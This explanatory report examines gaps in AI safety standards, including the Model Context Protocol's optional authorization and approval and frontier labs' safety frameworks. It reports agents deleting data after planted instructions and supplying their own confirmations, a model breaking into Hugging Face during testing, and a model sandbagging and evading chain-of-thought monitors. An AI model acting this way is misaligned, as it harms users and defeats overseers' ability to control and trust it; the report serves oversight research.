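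All three standards assume that a manufacturer can estimate its risks before comparing them with a criterion. Estimating risks is difficult with machine learning, because engineers can't tell how a neural network will behave by reading its code. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO and IEC have responded with documents that are not full International Standards.

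| Document | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Technical Report | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly Available Specification | Published December 2024 |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Machine learning in medical devices | Technical Specification | Published June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | AI and functional safety | Technical Specification | Committee drafts in June 2026 |

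The ISO/IEC Technical Report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. In the first, a camera with a neural network might stop a robot arm when a person comes close. In the second, a conventional light barrier might stop an arm that AI controls. In the third, engineers might use AI to help design the barrier. The person's safety depends directly on the network's output only in the first case. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on the report, Ladkin (2024) wrote that how to verify such a component was still "an open question".

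ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles, supplements the two car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to AI that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. The paper uses ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 for the conventional parts. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A driverless car would need all three.

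ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) helps developers argue that their AI poses no unreasonable risk, but they must still decide what is unreasonable. It covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. As a Publicly Available Specification, it will lapse in December 2030 unless the committee converts it.

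The medical guidance has a larger gap because it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The maker of a diagnostic chatbot that counts as a medical device must still set criteria for acceptable risk if it wants to conform to ISO 14971, but this guidance won't help it estimate how often the chatbot will give dangerous advice. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who had helped write the 2014 consensus paper, led the group that developed the guidance, according to Enzyme.

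The TS 22440 series is meant to set requirements for the subject the Technical Report covers. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. By June 2026, the comment period for all three drafts had closed, but the committee still had to agree on final texts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, engineers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards.

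In October 2025, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs, described the work in a mailing list message titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He found it "very interesting" to standardise safety and AI while people still debate what AI is. Functional safety standards grade safety functions by how reliable they have to be, and some people wanted only light rules for functions below the lowest grade. Kindermann was less sure, because he had seen people put data into a system and cheer when it behaved nicely. He wanted them to manage their requirements properly and prove that their concept was valid.

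He also saw a downside to waiting. He wrote that if an accident happened now, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI in a safety function, but that one day they might ask why he hadn't used it when it would have prevented the accident.

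## What happened when a protocol for AI agents made safety measures optional?

In June 2026, ISO and IEC were still drafting their requirements for AI in safety functions. Developers had already spent over a year and a half connecting AI models to files, databases and payment systems through a much looser specification, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published it in November 2024 and later donated it to a foundation. Its writers use the IETF's key words, but they left open whether a program that offers tools to AI models must check who is calling, and whether a person must approve what the model does. The second question is almost the same as asking whether an agent must check before deleting files.

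In 2025, OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP within four weeks, according to Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### How a tool call works

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, and the client is the part of the host that talks to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the newest revision, uses a weather lookup as its example:

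1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server replies with a list that includes `get_weather`, a short description and the input it needs, a location.
2. The user asks about the weather in New York. The host gives the model the question and the list, and the model chooses `get_weather` with the location "New York".
3. The client sends this call to the server.
4. The server returns the result: 72°F and partly cloudy.
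5. The host passes the result to the model, which answers the user.

A call to `delete_file` takes the same route. Authorization determines whether the server accepts the call in step 3. Approval lets a person stop the call before the server carries it out.

### Two open questions in five revisions

| Revision | Authorization | A person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement for remote servers | SHOULD |
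| March 2025 | OPTIONAL; rules based on OAuth 2.1 | SHOULD; servers can label tools as read-only or destructive |
| June 2025 | OPTIONAL; clients must request a token for one specific server | SHOULD; servers can send the user a question through the host |
| November 2025 | OPTIONAL; new preferred way for clients to identify themselves | SHOULD |
| July 2026 | OPTIONAL; stricter checks on where a login response came from | SHOULD; servers may question the user only while handling a request |

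The March 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) introduced the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", which is still in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Remote servers that use authorization SHOULD follow the OAuth-based rules. Servers on the user's computer SHOULD NOT follow those rules and should instead take their credentials from the computer's settings.

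The writers kept improving those rules. The March 2025 version required server developers to run their own authorization server, as a contributor explained in an AI Engineer talk. The June version let them rely on a separate one and tied each token to one server, so that a malicious server couldn't collect tokens that work elsewhere. In July 2026 the writers required clients to check which authorization server had sent a response, if the response names it. Including the name is only recommended. The writers expect to make it a MUST, but gave no date.

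All this applies only to servers that use authorization, which is optional. A remote server with no login therefore doesn't depart from the recommendation to use OAuth, but one that protects itself with a simple password-like key does. Servers also MUST "implement proper access controls", but the specification doesn't define "proper", so a tester would struggle to show that a server had broken the rule.

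The approval clause has barely changed since the first revision. That revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), says that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls, but that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". It recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another, without defining which operations are sensitive.

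### Why did the writers leave this open?

MCP began as a way to connect programs on the same computer. David Soria Parra, one of its creators, told the MLOps Community that the original version ran entirely over standard input and output, a basic channel between local programs. In this setup, the host program starts the server itself, so the user is usually "implicitly authenticated" (Stack Overflow, 2026) and a login would add little.

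This is a good reason to exempt local servers, but not remote ones, which the writers treat separately in the same clause. Some remote servers, such as a public weather service, don't need a login either. However, the official Model Context Protocol guide lists cases where authorization is "strongly recommended", including servers that handle a user's emails or documents. The writers could therefore have made authorization a MUST for those cases in the specification and left it optional for the rest.

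Early adoption mattered too. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that making the tool labels optional "kept the barrier to entry low for server authors", but that many servers lacked them. They also wrote that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to limit what an agent can reach, while large companies want more labels than exist. Requiring approval for every call could have driven those developers away.

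The labels were themselves a compromise. Justin Spahr-Summers, another of MCP's creators, had asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, since a malicious server can describe a destructive tool as read-only. The group settled on calling the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

### How many servers check who is calling?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 replied as a working MCP server would. Of these, 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or keys, which typically work until somebody replaces them.

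Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was an internal company server that its operator had left open by mistake, exposing more than 5,000 customer records.

Using OAuth didn't guarantee security. The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each, though they tested only servers that let clients register automatically and whose login they could complete. Flaws in automatic registration affected 97% of them. MCP's writers had recommended automatic registration in March 2025, using a protocol that the IETF had created to fill a gap in OAuth. They began phasing it out in favour of a newer method in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

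Other studies reached very different figures because they counted different things. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 public servers in July 2026 and found that 92% lacked OAuth, though some of those may have used keys instead. About 42% of the servers found in one round had disappeared three days later, so many were probably short-lived experiments. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry and flagged 9.6% for accepting network connections without authentication. Many servers in the registry may run only on a user's own computer, which would help explain the low figure.

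### How many applications ask the user?

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub and checked samples by hand. They found that 37% contained a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it, 77% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 91% kept logs. One in five had neither an approval step nor a switch.

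An application can contain an approval step that is off by default, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source products. Sixteen were toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. An AI agent traced the code that handles a tool call in each product. A second agent independently checked 20 of the products and reached the same result each time.

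| Default when the model calls an ordinary tool | Applications | Toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the server's labels | 1 | 0 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

Both studies cover the desktop application 5ire. Majeed and colleagues described it as asking users whether to allow a tool once, always or never, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The two teams may have examined different versions, or the feature may be off by default.

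Applications that normally ask the user to approve calls also differ in what they do when no user is present. The coding agent Crush approves the calls automatically. OpenAI's Codex CLI, which uses the labels to decide whether to ask, refused the test calls because nobody could approve them.

Twelve of the 16 toolkits let developers add an approval step, but none enables one by default. TLS 1.3 does the opposite with early data, requiring software to keep the risky feature off until an application requests it.

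### When each side relies on the other

A server can also protect the user by requesting confirmation through the host before it deletes anything. Yao and colleagues examined 1,000 servers from the official registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools, such as those that delete data or send money, had no confirmation step on the server.

They also found 168 tools that do ask the user by default. If the host can't pass the question on, 38 refuse to act, 30 go ahead anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself. MCP's writers don't specify whether a server should then proceed or refuse. The developers of one server for mapping software skip their own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most hosts in the study don't gate these calls.

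The researchers tested the danger on a harmless server that stored notes. They ran five inexpensive models through four toolkits, with an instruction to delete an extra note planted in text that the models would read. One model never deleted the extra note, but the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. In some of those runs, the server had demanded a confirmation and the model supplied it itself.

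The researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with each of the 25 applications to see how often both protections were missing. They then calculated the effects of three changes.

| Change | Destructive tools that run without enforced approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
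| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse if they can't ask the user | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The figures count combinations of products, not users or actual calls. The last column covers only tools that the researchers' software flagged as possibly destructive. The software missed many destructive tools, and including those raises the 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all 41 products.

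If hosts asked for the user's approval unless a tool was labeled safe, they would be applying MCP's existing default, which treats unlabeled tools as destructive. But hosts don't have to act on the labels, and in 39 of the 41 products a destructive label made no difference. Asking by default could also produce so many prompts for harmless actions that people stop reading them. The study didn't measure whether users read the prompts they get.

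### Who filled the gap?

Makers of commercial applications filled part of the gap. Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation. The share of combinations without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%, almost exactly the drop expected if all seven protected the user.

Other companies placed controls between the host and the server. The design rules in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* require every component to deny a request when an error occurs. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that can hold a tool call until somebody approves it, and *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) presents this as providing a control that MCP left to implementers. An official MCP extension, announced on the protocol's blog, lets organisations decide centrally which servers their staff can use. These measures mainly help people whose employer sets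 them up, while someone who installs a free application at home depends on its defaults.

Later revisions made authorization safer but kept it optional. The security company Tigera argues in *MCP’s Auth Hardening* that the July 2026 changes fix real problems in how a client proves its identity, but still leave implementers to authorize individual requests and keep an audit trail. Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth records the user's consent once, but the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards, including some the user never imagined.

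Approval is also harder to check than authorization, because a server can't see whether the host asked anyone. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, so a server could refuse destructive calls only where nobody had been asked. An official Model Context Protocol interest group still lists the relationship between labels and human approval as an open question. The maintainers had planned the next revision for December 2026, but the protocol's roadmap now gives a target of 30 March 2027.

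## What do frontier safety frameworks leave open?

An AI company that writes a frontier safety framework leaves difficult choices to itself, rather than to outside developers as MCP does, and governments have encouraged this.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from its models "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them, and to explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies were supposed to take advice, including from their home governments where appropriate, but they would choose the thresholds themselves.

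The commitments therefore left the companies to set the threshold of intolerable risk themselves. The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the commitments were voluntary, and they specified no consequence for a company that missed the deadline or chose a threshold that no model would ever reach.

### Five decisions that stay with the company

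A company can leave three questions open: when a model has reached a capability threshold, which safeguards the model then needs, and what happens if those safeguards aren't ready. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Risk must fall to "an acceptable level" |
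| When has a model reached a threshold? | Test results plus "holistic judgment" | Test results plus expert assessment |
| Which safeguards will future models need? | Not yet specified for the highest level, "Critical" | Google may decide when a model reaches a level |
| When must development stop? | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | If Google judges its security inadequate |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | "The appropriate governance function" |

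ISO 14971 divides risk into severity and probability, and OpenAI's framework settles only severity. It covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no acceptable probability for them. Suppose a model could enable an attack that would kill 5,000 people. One executive might accept a 1 in 100 chance of this each year, or 50 expected deaths annually. Another might insist on 1 in 100,000, or one expected death every 20 years. Both could say that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version, promised "stronger requirements" for using that phrase, but the framework mainly specifies what an internal safeguards report should contain. By contrast, an infusion pump maker must write down objective criteria before it judges its own product.

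Both companies also keep some freedom over the tests. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but its framework doesn't list them. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its dangerous levels, and may move an alert threshold if a model crosses it but still seems far from those levels. This can be sensible, since a model might set off an alert at 60% on a hacking test by solving all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. But if Google DeepMind doesn't publish the scores, outsiders can't tell whether a change made the alert more accurate or just more convenient for the company.

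A company can also measure its safeguards against its competitors'. Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability but accepts a lower one if, for example, it matches the protection on other companies' similar models. OpenAI sets stricter conditions. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

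*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks. It lists eight frameworks' conditions for halting development, and none for Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

A clause about halting can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what twelve companies had promised. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on every criterion and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

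Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best score earned by any company on each criterion. It was 54% in the paper's March 2026 revision.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
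| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The companies already track categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside those categories.

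The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than describe them. For loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, most offered only directions for research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling that of an executive risk officer.

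Some companies weakened their promises when they revised their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI described what it "would" do if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, including temporarily shutting down a system that made one more likely. In the version it published that August, xAI "may" do so. The new wording resembles the IETF's MAY, since a company that did nothing would still conform. As Stelling and colleagues point out, when a company revises its framework without giving a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

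The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They show whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and scoring involves judgment. The researchers also think low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. A company that scores 34% isn't necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 17%, but it has made more commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

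### OpenAI's two deferrals

OpenAI's 2025 framework defers two kinds of question and gives them opposite defaults.

One concerns its "research categories". These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet OpenAI's five criteria for full tracking, often because it can't yet measure them well. They include:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
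- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the AI models that monitor it
- replicating and surviving without human help

OpenAI promised to study these abilities, develop tests and review its findings "periodically", but it set no date and no High or Critical thresholds for them. Until it sets thresholds, it can keep developing and releasing models, although the framework lists some "potential" responses, such as an extra report on misalignment for models that reach a threshold in another category. OpenAI had previously tracked autonomy as a full category but moved most of it to research because it considered its account of the dangers too immature. That was probably more honest about what OpenAI could measure, but it left autonomy without a threshold.

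The gap also made a seemingly clear rule ambiguous. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. But the description of the danger next to that rule mentions such capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI has no threshold. The rule could be read as applying to every High model or only to an autonomous one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, included the word "probably" when it listed the requirement. In 2026, this ambiguity led to a dispute over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

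The other question OpenAI left open is which safeguards a model with Critical capability would need. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It used almost the same words for biological weapons and for AI that improves itself.

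This default resembles the ban on early data in TLS 1.3 and gives OpenAI a similar reason to write the missing standard. But an application's profile for early data went through the IETF, where outsiders could object. OpenAI alone decides when a model is Critical, what the missing standard should be and whether its safeguards meet it.

The timing of the halt depends on how OpenAI measures the capability. One test for self-improving AI is met only after a model has, for several months, produced new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI also included an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but gave no number for it.

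### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI had to apply its rule in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might be Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
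| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

None of the announcements describes a complete halt. The first, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reports that OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of the new controls. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and smaller-scale training continued after it.

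Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped on 7 August, since the point of halting is to avoid working on a dangerous model before the safeguards exist. On a lenient reading, it never had to stop, because it declared Astra Critical on the same day it declared the safeguards sufficient. The text partly supports the lenient reading, because it requires extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical but doesn't mention a halt. This lets a company keep working on a model while it prepares both the Critical designation and the safeguards.

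OpenAI had also expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model got this far. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to cover the company's legal duties, leaves the Preparedness Framework in force.

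The closest thing to a Critical standard is a passage in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for advanced attacks, and that can "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. It gives no figure for either. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards can catch requests that the model accepts. But without a required rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 91.5% meets the standard.

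OpenAI put the precautions into practice by isolating its test environments and monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring increased the compute needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. It also delayed parts of Astra's development. The halt rule may have encouraged these measures, but the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI an urgent reason to take many of them anyway.

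The research categories did less to slow the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI had listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research subjects 17 months earlier, but had not set a level of either that would block a release. However, the evasion mostly occurred when testers asked for it, and Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor in other tests.

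Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from research to release.

### Google DeepMind's unfinished work on deceptive models

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind (2025) warned that such a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. Its framework approached this danger through "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out what would help it reach its goal. That might include deceiving its overseers.

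The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* openly treated the subject as unfinished. It called its approach "illustrative only" and defined two levels:

1. The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. A possible response was to monitor its chain of thought automatically.
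2. Google can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's reasoning. In place of a safeguard, the table said "Future work".

The second entry left a serious question open without setting a default. Google didn't promise to stop developing a model that reached this level, or to keep it away from important systems, while the research continued.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, made Level 1 a regular part of the framework rather than an illustration, and named it "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Google now promises to periodically assess any model that reaches this level, and to add safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. This is a real improvement, but the conditions on misalignment safeguards apply only to external release and high-risk internal use, such as letting the model automate AI research, so Google can continue to develop the model without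 meeting them.

Version 3.1 no longer includes Level 2. Its higher levels depend on how much a model speeds up or automates AI research, and Google expects that misalignment could become a severe danger at those levels. But a model might learn to hide its intentions from a monitor long before it could replace a team of researchers. Google would still have to assess such a model under the Stealth level, and may well be working on the problem. However, readers who start with version 3.1 might not know that the 2025 version showed Google had no answer, and so might not ask whether it has found one since.

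Google also raised its recommended security for three categories of dangerous capability, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. However, in the 2025 version Google said it would update the framework at least once a year, while in the 2026 version it promises only to review it yearly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions since May 2024, so Google has revised the framework more often than either promise required.

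### Could the companies settle more now?

The companies mainly argue that they can't write detailed rules for models that don't exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes this argument central to its guidance on frameworks. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, it describes the challenge of preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". Google DeepMind also says it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier.

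Astra is an example. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before it had released any reasoning models. A detailed list of safeguards from that year would have omitted chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main protections OpenAI used in 2026, and might have required others that no longer worked.

This argument explains open questions about safeguards much better than those about risk tolerance. A company doesn't need to know how a future model will work to say whether it would accept a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing thousands of deaths. It may not be able to estimate that chance accurately, but publishing a limit would at least show what it was trying to achieve. A company also doesn't need new science to name the person who can stop a launch or to give auditors access. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice in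 governance, where companies can borrow from older industries.

Google also argues that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. If five companies protect a dangerous capability and a sixth releases it without safeguards, criminals will get it from the sixth. This is a reason for common rules, but companies can also use it as an excuse to lower their protection to match the weakest competitor. If they all do so, they can end up with less protection than any of them would have chosen alone.

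The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, doubts that better wording would be enough. Two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argued in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. The testers may have asked the wrong questions or given the model poor tools, or the model may be hiding what it can do. They also argued that tests can't reliably predict the next model's abilities. If they are right, a company could define every threshold and safeguard precisely and still fail to notice that a model had crossed a threshold.

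OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its framework treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. One remedy is to apply a rule as soon as the company can't rule out a dangerous ability, instead of waiting for proof. Google DeepMind does this in its Stealth level, and OpenAI used the same wording when it tightened security on 7 August. But OpenAI's written rule for halting development still refers to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI took 25 more days to decide that Astra had.

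## What did Anthropic do with the safety levels it had promised to define later?

OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt development at its highest danger level until it had specified safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, with an earlier deadline. Anthropic removed the deadline in 2025 and the promise to pause in 2026. Outsiders can trace these changes because Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of what changed.

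### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs.

| Level | Models | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Clearly no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | No safeguards needed |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2 | Safeguards defined and in use |
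| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive | Safeguards defined but not yet ready |
| ASL-4 | Not defined | Definition promised before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic planned to define one level at a time, always staying a level ahead of its models. It described this position as "building the airplane while flying it". The germs that belong in the highest biosafety level can be listed because they already exist, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model, and Anthropic expected any safeguards it wrote for one in 2023 to be out of date before they were needed.

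Anthropic's promise had two deadlines. It had to define the dangerous abilities of ASL-4, and tests for early signs of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In practice, that meant before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. It didn't have to write the ASL-4 safeguards until a model came close to ASL-4. It would then have to stop training until it had written them and put in place those against theft and escape.

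The default was therefore a ban while the question remained open. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever it could build more capable models than it could protect, and to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The ban would work only if Anthropic noticed the danger in time. It planned to test a model each time the model's "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning should come at 100. A test at 99 units would not trigger it, but the next test, at 396 units, would, with the model still well short of 600. If Anthropic had tested only after each eightfold increase, the next test would have come at 792 units, too late.

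Anthropic also published early guesses about ASL-4 so that it could start preparing. The level might cover models that could survive on their own in the real world, or that would greatly help a malicious group develop AI. It might require protection against theft by governments, which Anthropic thought would take several years of planning. It might also require checks by outside auditors and evidence that a model wouldn't try to undermine its developers' safety measures.

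This deferral was stronger than most in IETF and ISO documents because it had a trigger, a strict default and a sketch of the answer. But Anthropic was the only judge of whether a test result was a real warning or a false alarm. It could also change the policy to remove the trigger before it was met. Such a change required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

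### Where Anthropic fell short in the first year

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it disclosed four ways in which it had not fully followed version 1.0, and it changed the rule in each case. It lists all four in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

| Rule in version 1.0 | What Anthropic did | Rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished one round three days late | Test every six months |
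| Use five placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Used other tasks without updating the policy | No fixed tests |
| Set off the alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level | Didn't design the tests in one field to establish this margin | Informal estimates of how models will improve |
| Use nearly the best known methods to draw out a model's abilities | Left out some basic methods, such as letting the model reason in writing | Match the effort expected of real attackers |

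The second shortfall came from an accidental ambiguity in the policy. Anthropic had deliberately left the five tasks open to revision, calling them placeholders and writing that they would "almost certainly change substantially". But it had also promised to record every update to the policy before acting on it, and hadn't made clear whether new tasks counted as an update.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but the missing margin matters more because the test schedule depended on it. In the example above, a test at 396 units comes in time only if the danger begins at 600. Anthropic explained that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

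Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would decide that a model needed no further protection. Under version 1.0, a model reached the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy if it passed at least half of the tasks, and one success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Under version 2.0, Anthropic instead had to argue that the model was "sufficiently far" from each dangerous ability. In the changelog of version 3.4, the latest edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

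These are good reasons, and a written argument can use evidence that nobody foresaw when the policy was written. But an outsider who sees the results can check whether a model passed three tasks out of five, whereas Anthropic itself had to judge whether a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

### How the deadline disappeared

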